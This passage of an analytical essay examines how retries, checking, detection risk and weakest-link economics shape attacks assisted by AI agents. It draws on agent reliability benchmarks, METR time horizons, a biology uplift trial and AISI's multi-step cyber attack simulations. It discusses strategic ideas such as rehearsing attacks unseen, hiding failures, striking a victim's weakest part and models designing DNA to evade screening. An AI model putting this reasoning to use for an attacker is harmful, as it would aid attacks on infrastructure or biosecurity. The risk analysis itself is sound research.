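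A much larger set of retries comes from Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*. They gave 18 models 507 office tasks, such as refunding part of an order or updating an insurance claim, and ran each model 20 times on every task. A program checked whether the right records had changed and no others had. Four of the models did as follows:

| Model | Success on one try | At least one success in 20 | Tasks never completed | Tasks always completed |
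|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 106 | 241 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 91.1% | 45 | 128 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 71.0% | 147 | 231 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 93.9% | 31 | 68 |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 solve almost the same share of tasks on one try, but allowing 20 tries raises that share by 13 percentage points for Astra and 37 for Kimi. Astra tends to solve a task every time or never, while Kimi's results vary more from one try to the next. A business would prefer Astra for its consistency, but an attacker who can discard failures would prefer Kimi, which ranked sixth on single tries and first when one success in 20 was enough. Kimi's weights are also open, so people can run it on their own computers. A safety evaluator who ranks models by their success on one try could therefore worry about the wrong one.

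Retries helped less in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026). One of Anthropic's Sonnet models attempted 87 tasks five times each and passed in 19% of runs. If every attempt had independently had that chance of success, the model would have passed 66% of the tasks at least once. It passed only 24 tasks (28%) at least once, and 12 of those on all five attempts.

Some published measures of reliability are unsuitable for assessing attacks. In one category of the data-analysis tasks in *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), 11 of 13 agents never got all three attempts at a task right. Most businesses would reject agents that unreliable, but an attacker needs only one of the three attempts to work.

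Agents may well stay inconsistent as they improve. *AI is Getting Wiser and Less Dumb* (2026) describes tests in which newer models were much more accurate than older ones but hardly more consistent, and were no more likely to take the same path each time they attempted a task. This variation is a nuisance in ordinary use, but it makes retries more valuable because a new path may avoid the old mistake.

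### Long tasks and METR's time horizons

Retries help much more if an attacker can check the work along the way. Ord's original proposal, a constant chance of failure for each minute a person would need, gives a simple way to see this. An agent's chance of completing a task is

0.5^(t/h)

where t is how long the task takes a person and h is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time. If h is one hour, the agent completes an eight-hour task 0.4% of the time, and ten tries at the whole task raise that only to 4%. But suppose the attacker can divide the task into eight one-hour parts and check each one before starting the next. Up to ten tries at each part then give a 99% chance of finishing, and on average this takes only about 16 tries in total.

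Ord took the good fit of the constant failure rate as a hint that agents were not very good at recovering from their earlier mistakes. Checks between the parts of a task do some of this recovery for them. Sinha and colleagues found that some models made more mistakes when they could see a record of earlier ones. A fresh copy of the model avoids this because it sees no such record, but it also learns nothing from the failure.

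Retries can also let agents reach a dangerous level of reliability years earlier. When Ord wrote, the length of task that agents could complete was doubling every seven months. He calculated that, at that pace, agents would reach 99% reliability on tasks of a given length about four years after reaching 50%. An agent with 50% reliability already has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in seven independent tries. Ord has since abandoned the assumption of a constant failure rate, and real tries are not independent, so these figures show the most that retries could achieve. Retries would not help with the third of two-hour tasks that GPT-5 always failed.

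METR calls the length h an agent's 50% time horizon. It measures the difficulty of the tasks the agent can do, not how long the agent can work alone. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, tested in March 2026, had a horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. METR warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few long tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

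The intervals leave out some of the uncertainty:

- The choice of curve matters. METR (2026) found that reasonable alternatives would shorten recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and lengthen their 80% horizons by up to 100%.
- The human times are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error in them could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.
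- Equal ratios don't mean equal progress. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks between two and 30 minutes long were almost equally hard for AI, so going from three minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

High reliability is even harder to measure. METR (2026) estimated that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks at each length, of which far fewer than 1% could be faulty. Ord points out that two curves that fit the existing data about equally well give 99% horizons that differ by a factor of 20. This uncertainty matters less to an attacker who can retry, and so can work with low success rates. An agent with ten independent tries needs only a 7% chance of success on each to have an even chance of succeeding at least once. Published horizons, which are for 50% and 80% success rates, therefore understate the length of task that someone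 who can keep trying could complete.

METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks. The resulting update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some of them are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding.

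### Knowing which try worked

Poor judgment limits what an attacker gains from retries as well as from single attempts, because someone has to pick out the try that worked. Suppose a checker recognises 90% of successes but also accepts 10% of failures. At the weak step, where only one try in ten works, 9% of tries are successes that pass the check and another 9% are failures that pass it. However many times the attacker tries, the first result to pass is a real success only half the time. If the checker accepts 1% of failures instead, that figure rises to 91%, so an attacker with unlimited tries depends more on the accuracy of the check than on the quality of the work.

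An attacker can check some steps almost perfectly, such as whether a stolen password opens an account. Other steps have no quick check, so the attacker has to rely on judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A model that can't recognise a good design gains little from producing a hundred designs unless a person reads them all.

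Agents can also fail to notice that a simple job has gone wrong. Li and colleagues found that many failed runs looked complete because they ended cleanly after the agent had changed some records. In most failures, the agent did not recover from an error or an unsuccessful search, and sometimes it carried on as if the action had worked. In about another 10% of failures, averaged across the models, the agent made a change that went through but was wrong, such as updating the wrong customer's record.

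Newer models may be better at judging their own success. In the web-search test described in *AI is Getting Wiser and Less Dumb*, older models were overconfident, while GPT-5.4 was underconfident, reporting 25% confidence when it was right 75% of the time. Underconfidence does less harm when retries are cheap, because the agent only throws away some good results, whereas an overconfident agent stops at a bad one.

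### Failures that someone notices

A failed attack may alert the police or the intended victim. Let d be the probability that a failed try ends the whole effort. The first try succeeds with probability p. With probability (1 − p)(1 − d), it fails but the attacker can try again from the same position. The chance of eventual success with unlimited tries is therefore

p / (1 − (1 − p)(1 − d))

For the whole five-step route, with p at 8.1%, this gives:

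| Chance that a failed try ends the effort | Eventual success |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 1% | 90% |
| 20% | 31% |
| 50% | 15% |
| 100% | 8% |

When the risk of discovery, d, is 20%, the first ten tries give a 29% chance of success. Further tries add little because the risk of discovery limits the chance of eventual success. Halving d doubles the odds of eventual success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure), so an attacker may gain as much from hiding failures as from avoiding them.

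The attacker's chance of success also depends on which step is exposed to detection. Suppose the attacker can repeat four of the steps in private until they work, while each failure at the fifth has a 20% chance of ending the effort. The route succeeds 36% of the time if the exposed step is the weak one, but 99% of the time if it is one of the strong ones, because the attacker can then repeat the weak step unseen. Watching for failures at the hardest step, for example through the suppliers of laboratory materials, is therefore much more useful than watching an easy one.

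Attackers can sometimes continue after they are noticed. When Binance shut its hackers out, they kept what they had learned about the company, so their next attempt was probably better than the first. The formula doesn't account for this learning, or for victims improving their defences after each failed attempt.

### Which steps retries can rescue

Retries help most when a step takes few resources to repeat, its results are easy to check, and outsiders can't see the attempts. One example is looking for a flaw in a program on one's own computer. The attacker can run thousands of copies of a model and read only the results that pass a test, so a low success rate at such a step gives very little protection.

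Laboratory work is harder to repeat. A failed experiment may use up weeks of work and scarce materials, and repeated orders may attract attention. If each try takes 20 days, ten tries take more than six months, however fast the AI system is at everything else. Some experiments also give misleading results, so the attacker may build on a failure without knowing it.

Retries can't make up for unreliability in the last step of the coup in the earlier example, because a group that loses the fighting is unlikely to get another chance. They also help little when it takes years to learn whether a plan has succeeded.

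Attackers can sometimes make a step easier to repeat. Someone who builds a copy of a company's computer network can rehearse a break-in there as often as necessary, then attack the real network once. An attack that looks to outsiders like a single risky attempt may therefore follow hundreds of unseen failures on the copy. These rehearsals help only as far as the copy resembles the original.

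## Building a thing versus breaking it

Retries help an attacker who has to get every step in a series right. Breaking something that already works can be much easier, because making one essential part fail may be enough.

Charles Jones applies this difference to AI in *AI and Our Economic Future* (Journal of Economic Perspectives, summer 2026), warning that weak links slow AI's benefits but may bring its dangers forward. In a podcast interview for Stanford's business school (McDowell 2026), he described a chain of 20 links. Even if machines make 17 of them infinitely strong, the other three still limit the chain's strength. But anyone who wants the chain to fail can break whichever link is easiest to break.

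Jones's examples include hackers who use AI to take down the electricity grid, set bank balances to zero or break into a virology laboratory. He thinks that within five years, if not already, AI will match the best software engineers at everything they do on a computer. He was relieved when his simulations first showed that AI's benefits would take decades, because he thought an AI-designed virus might take just as long. He has since realised that harm could come much faster than the benefits, and is probably more worried than he was a year earlier.

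This argument fits making a new virus less well than it fits hacking. Jones acknowledges that making a virus might require a laboratory and several rounds of design, so it is a building task with its own weak links.

### The victim's production function

In the five-step route, each q was the chance that the attacker completed a step. When the aim is to break something, Kremer's function describes the victim instead. Each q is now the chance that one of the victim's parts keeps working, and the attacker succeeds if any part fails:

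Chance of failure = 1 − q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

A system of 100 essential parts, each of which fails 0.1% of the time, fails 9.5% of the time if the failures are independent.

That figure describes accidents, which happen at random, but an attacker can choose where to strike. Suppose 99 of the parts withstand an attack 99.9% of the time and the remaining one withstands it only 70% of the time. An attack on a randomly chosen part succeeds 0.4% of the time, while an attack on the weakest part succeeds 30% of the time. Making the other 99 parts perfect would not lower that 30%.

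An AI system with a jagged capability profile also finds it easier to break things than to build them. The system in the five-step route has four capabilities at 95% and one at 10%, so it can build something that needs all five only 8% of the time. Suppose a victim needs five parts to keep working, and each of the five capabilities is enough to break one of them. The system can use any of its four stronger capabilities and succeed 95% of the time. A lagging capability gives people some protection from harms that require an attacker to build something, but almost none if the attacker can do the same harm by using a stronger capability to break something.

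Breaking a part can still take several steps. An attacker may have to find the part, get access to it and disable it. If each step works 80% of the time, the attack succeeds 51% of the time. The Binance hackers spent months on their attack. But an attacker can choose among targets, which improves the chance of finding one that doesn't require a capability the attacker lacks.

### Weakest links and best shots

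Economists had studied a similar problem with public goods, such as flood defences, which protect everyone, regardless of who pays for them. In the standard theory, the sum of everyone's contributions determined how much of the good everybody got. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) described two other rules. With a weakest-link good, the smallest contribution determines what everybody gets, as when each person is responsible for one link of a chain. With a best-shot good, everybody gets the benefit of the largest contribution, as when many teams look for a cure and only one has to find it.

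Varian (2004), in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied these rules to the reliability and security of computer systems, which he compared to the defences of a city. If attackers can climb over a wall at its lowest point, the city is only as safe as that point. If the city has several walls, one inside another, its safety depends only on the highest.

In a weakest-link system, nobody gains from being more careful than the least careful person. So in Varian's model, the person with the least to gain from reliability, relative to the cost of providing it, sets the standard for everyone. Adding people makes the system less reliable, because the group is more likely to include someone who makes little effort. For example, if each supplier of a system has a 95% chance of being careful, there is a 60% chance that ten suppliers are all careful, but only a 0.6% chance that a hundred are.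 If everyone had the same costs and benefits, the size of the group would make no difference.

Hirshleifer found that people fall less far short of the ideal contribution with weakest-link goods than under the standard rule, because each person's effort can decide the outcome. He thought this explained why disasters bring out so much unselfish behaviour. But people who are willing to match each other's efforts may still all settle for too little. Varian's solution is a legal standard of care, with liability for anyone who falls below it. Making people pay for every failure, careless or not, does not generally produce the right amount of effort.

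Varian also modelled a contest between a defender and an attacker. The side whose effort costs less relative to what it has at stake has the advantage. Suppose effort costs both sides $1 a unit, the defender values the system at $100 and the attacker would gain $50 from its failure. The attacker gives up, and the defender makes just enough effort to deter it. If AI cuts the attacker's cost to 40 cents, the advantage switches, and the defender has to make the greatest effort possible. If AI instead cuts both sides' costs to 40 cents, the defender keeps the advantage.

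This model treats defence as a single effort, but a defender who has to protect 100 essential parts equally well may have to repeat that effort 100 times, while the attacker makes it only once. AI could therefore help attackers more than defenders even if it makes each task equally easy for both.

Defenders can at least reinforce a part that attackers are known to prefer. *The Optimal Defense of Networks of Targets* (Kovenock and Roberson, 2017) models two sides that choose at the same time how much force to put on each target, and the side with more force wins it. If losing one target brings down the network, the attacker's best strategy is to strike at most one target, chosen at random so that the defender can't concentrate on it. In an experiment that Kovenock and Roberson report, attackers struck a single random target more than 80% of the time. The share was almost 45% when luck played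 a larger part in who won each target.

### Systems with backups

A system with a spare for every part is much harder to break. *The Weakest Link Fallacy*, a web page on computer security, rejects the popular saying that a system is only as secure as its weakest link. Good designers of secure systems add more protection than they strictly need, as designers of bridges and aircraft do, so that one failure doesn't break the whole system.

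Suppose each of the 100 parts has a backup that also fails 0.1% of the time. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least one part fails along with its backup is 0.01%, compared with a 9.5% chance of failure without backups. The attacker now has to break both a part and its backup, so at least some of the attack is a job in which everything has to go right. Kovenock and Roberson find that attackers going after a network with this kind of redundancy strike every target in it, because one surviving target would save the network.

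A backup helps much less if it has the same flaw as the original. If one failure in ten affects both, the chance that the system fails is about 1%, a hundred times higher than with independent backups. The same attack may work on two copies of the same software, however reliable each is in ordinary use.

Sienicki and Sienicki see a similar danger in the economy, where widespread use of similar AI systems could cause many organisations to make the same mistakes or have the same vulnerabilities. They think automation can also make the economy more resilient if the systems are varied and there are reliable fallbacks. A company that replaces ten different programs with one AI model may therefore have fewer failures on most days but a greater chance of everything failing at once.

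### When losses exceed cost shares

Jones's argument also depends on how much a broken link harms the rest of the chain. Under Hulten's theorem, an economists' rule of thumb for efficient economies, a percentage change in one industry's productivity changes total output by that percentage times the industry's sales as a share of GDP. If an industry with sales of 4% of GDP becomes 10% less productive, output falls by about 0.4%.

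*The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (Baqaee and Farhi, 2019) shows why Hulten's theorem can fail badly for large shocks. Electricity production and Walmart both have sales of roughly 4% of American GDP, so the theorem predicts the same damage from losing the same share of either. But a large loss of electricity would do more damage, because most factories can't run without power, while Walmart's shoppers can go to another supermarket.

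A shortage also changes an industry's share of GDP. If customers have no good alternative, they pay much more for what remains. Suppose oil accounts for 2% of spending and supply falls by 10%. Hulten's theorem predicts a loss of 0.2% of output. If the shortage raises oil's share to 8%, the average share during the fall is 5%, and the loss is about 0.5%. Baqaee and Farhi used a similar correction for the oil shocks of the 1970s, which raised their estimate of the damage from 0.23% to 0.61% of world output.

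The same mathematics explains why improvements can add little to output. If an input makes up 1% of costs and has an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, having ten times as much of it raises output by only 0.9%, but losing 90% of it lowers output by 8.3%. Baqaee and Farhi find this asymmetry between good and bad shocks in a model of American industries. They also calculate that cost disease reduced total American productivity growth between 1948 and 2014 by 20 percentage points. So economists have evidence for both parts of Jones's claim that complementary tasks limit the gains from a breakthrough and magnify the losses from a breakdown.

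These results concern whole industries. Firms within an industry are usually substitutes, so if one fails, the others can make up for some of the loss. An attack on one bank would therefore do much less damage than an equally successful attack on a payment system that all banks use. But even the corrected estimate for the oil shocks is well under 1% of world output, so a loss that is large relative to an industry's size can still be small relative to the world economy.

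### Germany without Russian gas

Germany got about 55% of its gas from Russia in 2021. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Germans argued about what would happen if the gas stopped. The head of BASF, the world's largest chemical company, warned that a cutoff could destroy the economy, and studies paid for by trade unions and business groups predicted that output would fall by 6% to 12%. Bachmann and other economists predicted a loss of 1% to 3% in the first year. The German chancellor called their prediction an irresponsible use of mathematical models.

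Russia reduced the flow through its main pipeline in June and stopped it at the end of August. *The Power of Substitution* (Moll, Schularick and Zachmann, 2023) reports that Germany bought gas from other countries and used about 20% less gas overall. Industry cut its use by 26% and households by 17%. Production in sectors such as chemicals and glass fell by up to 20%, but total industrial production hardly changed. German GDP grew by almost 2% in 2022 as a whole, although it shrank by 0.4% in the last quarter and stayed roughly flat afterwards.

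Moll and colleagues were among the economists who made the 1% to 3% forecast, so they were judging their own work. They acknowledge that actual GDP doesn't show what would have happened without the cutoff. But a 12% loss would mean the economy would otherwise have grown by about 12%, which is absurd. GDP also doesn't reflect some of the hardship. German workers' real wages fell more in 2022 than in any other year since 1950.

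Their explanation is that even a very limited ability to replace gas makes a huge difference. If output needed gas in fixed proportion, 20% less gas would mean 20% less output. With an elasticity of just 0.05, the loss is 2.7%. That figure implies that gas makes up about 1% of costs, and the same formula can show what larger losses would do:

| Share of the input lost | Loss of output, σ = 0 | Loss of output, σ = 0.05 | Loss of output, σ = 0.5 |
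|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 20% | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 50% | 36% | 1.0% |
| 90% | 90% | 87% | 8.3% |

With σ at 0.05, losing 20% of the gas is manageable, but losing half would be a disaster. Germany avoided the larger loss partly because it could import gas from elsewhere. The case is good evidence against the idea that disrupting any one input stops all production, but it is much weaker evidence that an economy could withstand an attack that removes most of an input and its substitutes at the same time.

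An attack could also differ from the gas cutoff by damaging the systems people use to find substitutes, as hackers might do by disabling banks or communications. Hassan (2023), in *Discussion of The Power of Substitution*, stresses that the forecast assumed people could still tell from prices where gas was scarce, and thinks good policy was essential to the outcome.

Advance warning also helps a country adapt. Russia began withholding gas in the summer of 2021, a year before the main cuts, whereas a computer attack might come with no notice. But Moll and colleagues calculate that Germany could have coped with a cutoff at the end of March 2022, five months before the gas actually stopped. Its stores would still have been about 25% full at the end of the next winter, compared with around 65% in reality. Large stocks can give a country time to adapt to a sudden shock, but it can't store a working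 payment system in the same way.

### A flaw in shared software

Suppose someone finds a serious flaw in a programming language that most websites use. All those sites have the same vulnerability, but each runs its own copy of the software, so breaking into one leaves the others working. An attacker who wanted to bring down most of the web would have to attack a great many sites before their owners installed a fix.

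The damage then depends on how fast attackers are relative to owners. If attackers break into 5% of the remaining vulnerable sites each day while owners repair 20% of them, attackers eventually get into one site in five. If AI doubles only the attackers' speed, they get into one in three. If it also doubles the speed of repairs, the figure goes back to one in five.

Owners could also take their sites offline until they had installed the repair. That would keep attackers out but cause some of the same disruption as a successful attack.

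### Repair and irreversible harm

The damage from a broken link depends on how long it stays broken. If an attack stops half of a country's economy for ten days, the country loses about 1.4% of a year's output. If the stoppage lasts a year, the country loses 50%.

Fast repair can also make up for unreliable parts. Suppose each of 100 essential parts works for 1,000 days on average before someone breaks it, and then takes ten days to repair. Each part works 99% of the time, but all 100 are working at once only 37% of the time. Cutting the repair time to one day raises that to 90%, the same improvement as making breakdowns ten times rarer.

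But repair is also a production process with weak links. Engineers who restore a power grid need transport, communications and spare parts, some of which may depend on the grid. Sienicki and Sienicki describe how disruption can spread, with logistics failures causing shortages and communications failures delaying the response. An attacker who breaks several systems at once could therefore turn a ten-day stoppage into a much longer one. This takes more work than breaking one link, and each extra target adds a step that can fail.

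Some harm is permanent even if engineers repair the broken system quickly. If a hospital loses power for a day, patients may die. The harm is worst when the broken part was containing something that spreads by itself. If hackers caused a virology laboratory to release a dangerous virus, fixing its computers would not contain the virus again. The hackers could do this without the laboratory skill needed to make a virus. But they could release only what the laboratory already held, and there may be no laboratory that holds a virus that could threaten civilisation.

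Extinction or permanent collapse would require much more than breaking one link. Suppose 100 separate communities could each survive and rebuild alone, and an attacker has a 90% chance of destroying any one of them. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of destroying all of them is about 0.003%. Humanity's survival is then a best-shot good, because one surviving community is enough, and the attacker, like a firm in the O-ring model, has to get every task right.

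The weak point in that calculation is its assumption that the communities' defences fail independently. A virus that got past one community's defences might get past the others' for the same reason, which would make the chance of destroying them all much closer to 90%. Damage to power grids and banks is less likely to be permanent, because people elsewhere can send help. Such damage also wouldn't by itself give anyone lasting control over a country, since an attacker who wants to rule it has to keep enough of it working.

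## Evidence from biological and computer attacks

If the O-ring argument is right and AI improves every step of an attack except one, the remaining step should still limit the attack. Comparing biological and computer attacks is a useful test of this prediction because making a biological weapon takes skilled laboratory work, at which AI lags, while many computer attacks need no physical work.

### A laboratory trial with beginners

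*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI helps beginners with laboratory biology. The trial recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. It randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet. The other 77 could also use the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

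Participants worked alone and could repeat a task as often as they liked. Their only training was in safety, plus a short course on using AI. The five tasks used low-risk materials and represented the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Judges who didn't know which group a sample came from decided whether it met a fixed standard.

| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
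| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The last row shows the trial's main measure, the number of people who completed all three core tasks. Four people with AI and five without it did so, which means AI made no detectable difference to completing the full set.

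AI may have helped with single tasks. The AI group did better at four of the five, although only the difference in growing cells was close to statistically significant. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% of those with AI grew the cells successfully, compared with 63% of those without it. That difference is statistically significant, but the study tested several outcomes without adjusting for the higher chance of a false positive. People with AI also finished this task about six days earlier, but the time saved did not visibly help them complete the sequence.

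### Checking the product rule

*Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, describes the chance of completing the sequence as the product of the chances for each task, as in Kremer's function. The published rates allow a rough check. Participants had to grow cells before they could try to produce a virus, so everyone who produced a virus had already passed the cell task. If success at the other two core tasks was independent, the chance of completing all three was 2.8% with AI (15.6% × 18.2%) and 2.2% without it (18.4% × 11.8%). About four of the 153 participants should then have completed the sequence, but nine did.

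Nine is a small number, but chance alone would rarely produce a gap this large. The most likely reason is that some people are better at laboratory work in general, so those who succeeded at one hard task were more likely to succeed at the next. Dropouts explain little of the gap, because it is almost as large among people who attended nearly every session.

The product rule also predicts how much AI should have helped. The success rate with AI was 1.54 times the rate without it for producing a virus and 0.85 times for assembling DNA, so the rate for the whole sequence should have been about 1.3 times as high. The AI group would then have had six or seven successes instead of four, a difference far too small for the trial to detect. Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model and got almost the same estimate for the core sequence, 1.32, with a range from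 0.69 to 2.35.

The minimum rule predicts a similar gain, because the success rate at the hardest core task was 12% without AI and 16% with it. The trial is compatible with both rules, so it can't show which better predicts AI's effect.

### Hands, knowledge or the beginner

AI helped beginners much more with biology tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang 2026), beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as beginners with only the internet. The study used eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity, and participants had up to 13 hours for the longest. Beginners with AI also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets where the two could be compared.

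The uncertainty range around that 4.16 is 2.63 to 6.87. For a typical laboratory task, Hong and colleagues estimate the effect of AI at between 0.74 and 2.62, so the two ranges do not quite overlap. The studies had different participants and tasks, but the contrast suggests that much of the gain in knowledge did not carry over to laboratory work.

The details of the trial don't fit very well with the obvious explanation, that laboratory work needs trained manual skills a chatbot can't provide. Growing cells depends heavily on skills usually learned from a mentor, yet it is the task with the clearest sign of help from AI. The AI group did slightly worse than the others at assembling DNA, where the models had to analyse genetic sequences and recommend materials, and often got these wrong. Participants with AI first requested materials sooner than the others, but they were no better at requesting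 the right ones.

The lagging capability in 2025 may therefore have been partly a kind of knowledge, which greatly affects how long it will lag. Hong and colleagues note that newer AI systems specialised in biology make significantly fewer errors in analysing sequences. Better software could remove that obstacle without any progress in robotics. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, reports that AI agents can increasingly do some biological design work by themselves.

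The beginners may also have been a weak link. In Zhang, models working alone often did better than beginners using them, so the beginners were not getting the best out of the models. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work, and heavier users of AI were not detectably better at growing cells. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. A user who asks better questions and recognises bad answers might get much more from the same model.

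### What a low completion rate can show

Only about 6% of participants completed the sequence, so the trial can rule out a huge effect but not a moderate one. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it, and outside forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. At the rates they found, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, an increase that most people would consider alarming.

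The AI group showed signs of partial progress. When the researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had the higher completion rate at all but one, the final step of assembling DNA. A longer trial might have turned this progress into completed sequences, unless extra time doesn't help with the last steps.

One in 17 beginners completed the core tasks within eight weeks, whether or not they had a model. This is evidence that the models of mid-2025 gave beginners little help, but it does not show that beginners can't do the tasks.

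A real attack would be harder than the trial in some ways and easier in others. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to join the tasks into one project, so a real attack would take more steps. But a real attacker could spend longer than eight weeks, use newer models or already have some training. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* leaves open whether such trials over- or underestimate AI's real-world effect. It recommends repeating them every six months and starting to design trials with experts.

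Trials with experts matter because AI's help is most valuable to people like the biologist in the earlier example. Axios' *A convergence of biological risks* describes a case from legitimate science of experts working with AI, in which Stanford researchers used it to create new viruses that infect bacteria. This still took a huge amount of manual work. Creating a virus that infects people would take many more steps.

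Even a large gain in beginners' laboratory skill need not raise the danger in proportion. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters considered a hypothetical future trial in which AI made beginners five times as successful. They associated that result with a doubling of the chance of a human-caused outbreak. The risk would double if a quarter of it came from people whom AI made five times as successful and the rest stayed the same. A doubling would also make sense if obstacles outside the laboratory held many attackers back.

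### Few biological attacks to learn from

In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University, says there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history. That is too few to show whether a lack of knowledge is what prevents more of them.

American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedicine every year, yet the deadliest biological attack in modern American history, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people. The O-ring explanation is that even experts find at least one step too hard. A rival explanation is that almost nobody with the skill wants to commit mass murder. If that is right, the lack of attacks is weak evidence that they are difficult, and AI is dangerous mainly because it could give the skill to people who already have the motive.

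The 1995 chemical attack on the Tokyo subway shows how a route can fail at a late step. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo made the nerve agent sarin but did not work out how to release it effectively. The attack killed 14 people and severely injured 50. With an effective release, it might have killed hundreds of people or more, so the failure of one step reduced the harm but did not prevent it.

AI models can also fail to combine two things they can do separately. Transformer reports on a test that Anthropic used for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. Every model tested could design DNA that worked or DNA that got past suppliers' safety screening, but none could reliably design DNA that did both. Scoring the two abilities separately would have made the models look more dangerous than they were.

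### Costs along an attack chain

Computer attacks are so common that researchers can study which steps have held attackers back. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), from Google DeepMind, divides attacks into phases, such as gathering information about the target, and looks for bottlenecks, which are phases where attackers face major difficulties and defenders have a better chance to disrupt the attack as a result.

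The researchers put together a set of representative attack chains and asked experts to estimate the relative costs of the phases in past attacks. They then considered which of the difficult phases AI could automate or simplify, given what models can do in safety tests.

Suppose an attack costs $100,000, of which $80,000 goes on one phase. If AI made all the other phases free, the attack would still cost $80,000, but halving the cost of the expensive phase would reduce the total to $60,000. A model's average score across all phases would not show this difference. Because the framework accounts for how much the attacker spends on each phase, it is closer to Baumol's cost disease than to Kremer's function.

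The resources each phase took in past attacks can become a poor guide to future ones. Once AI makes the most demanding phase easy, another phase becomes the bottleneck. Attackers may also switch to a chain of phases that wasn't in the original set.

### Simulated networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can carry out all the steps of a cyber attack in sequence. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes two of its simulations, a 32-step attack on a company's network and a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. AISI compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Performance rose by a similar amount each time AISI multiplied the computing power available to a model during the attack, with no sign of levelling off. An attacker can therefore get somewhat further through an attack by paying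 for more computing power, without a better model.

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found that it continued to improve on earlier models in self-contained hacking challenges and improved significantly in multi-step attacks. In later tests, it became the first model to complete both simulations, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

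Under the product rule, a model needs to succeed at each step nearly 98% of the time to complete a 32-step attack half the time, though a lower rate is enough if it can recover from its mistakes. Either way, an attack's length no longer gives much protection when AI can do every step.

The simulations didn't test whether models could avoid detection, as real attackers must. Nobody was defending the networks, and models lost no points for setting off alarms. If defenders had a 5% chance of noticing and stopping the attack at each step, even an attacker who made no mistakes would complete all 32 steps only 19% of the time. Tom Quinn reported for the news site Digit that, after its first tests of Mythos Preview, AISI could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems. The simulations are therefore good evidence that AI can do the technical steps, but they can't rule out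 that it lags in some other capability that matters on real networks.

AISI has also looked for weaknesses in its own computer systems. One model found a way for an ordinary user to reach other people's work and data by combining five steps, and the search cost less than £150. AISI's engineers could understand the path once they saw it, but they thought a routine review would probably have missed it. The attack needed all five steps, so blocking any one would have stopped it. AI that finds such chains is therefore useful to defenders if they run it before attackers do.

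### Finding flaws and exploiting them

To break in through a previously unknown flaw in a program, an attacker must find the flaw and then develop a way to exploit it. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, a June 2026 review by the research group Epoch AI, examined the public evidence on both abilities. It found a large gain in exploiting flaws, with Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the earlier trend and well ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

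It was unclear how much better the model was at finding flaws. Reports of new flaws rose sharply under Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for securing important software, but so did spending on the search. If ten times as much money leads to ten times as many discoveries, the model may be no better than its predecessors. An attacker with a large budget might not care about the difference, since a longer search can replace a more skilful one, as with retries. The difference matters more to forecasters, because a sudden increase in spending is not evidence of a sudden increase in ability.

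An attacker must both find a software flaw and exploit it, while a defender who finds a flaw can repair it without exploiting it. Progress at finding flaws therefore helps both sides, but progress at exploiting them mostly helps attackers, especially when software owners are slow to install repairs.

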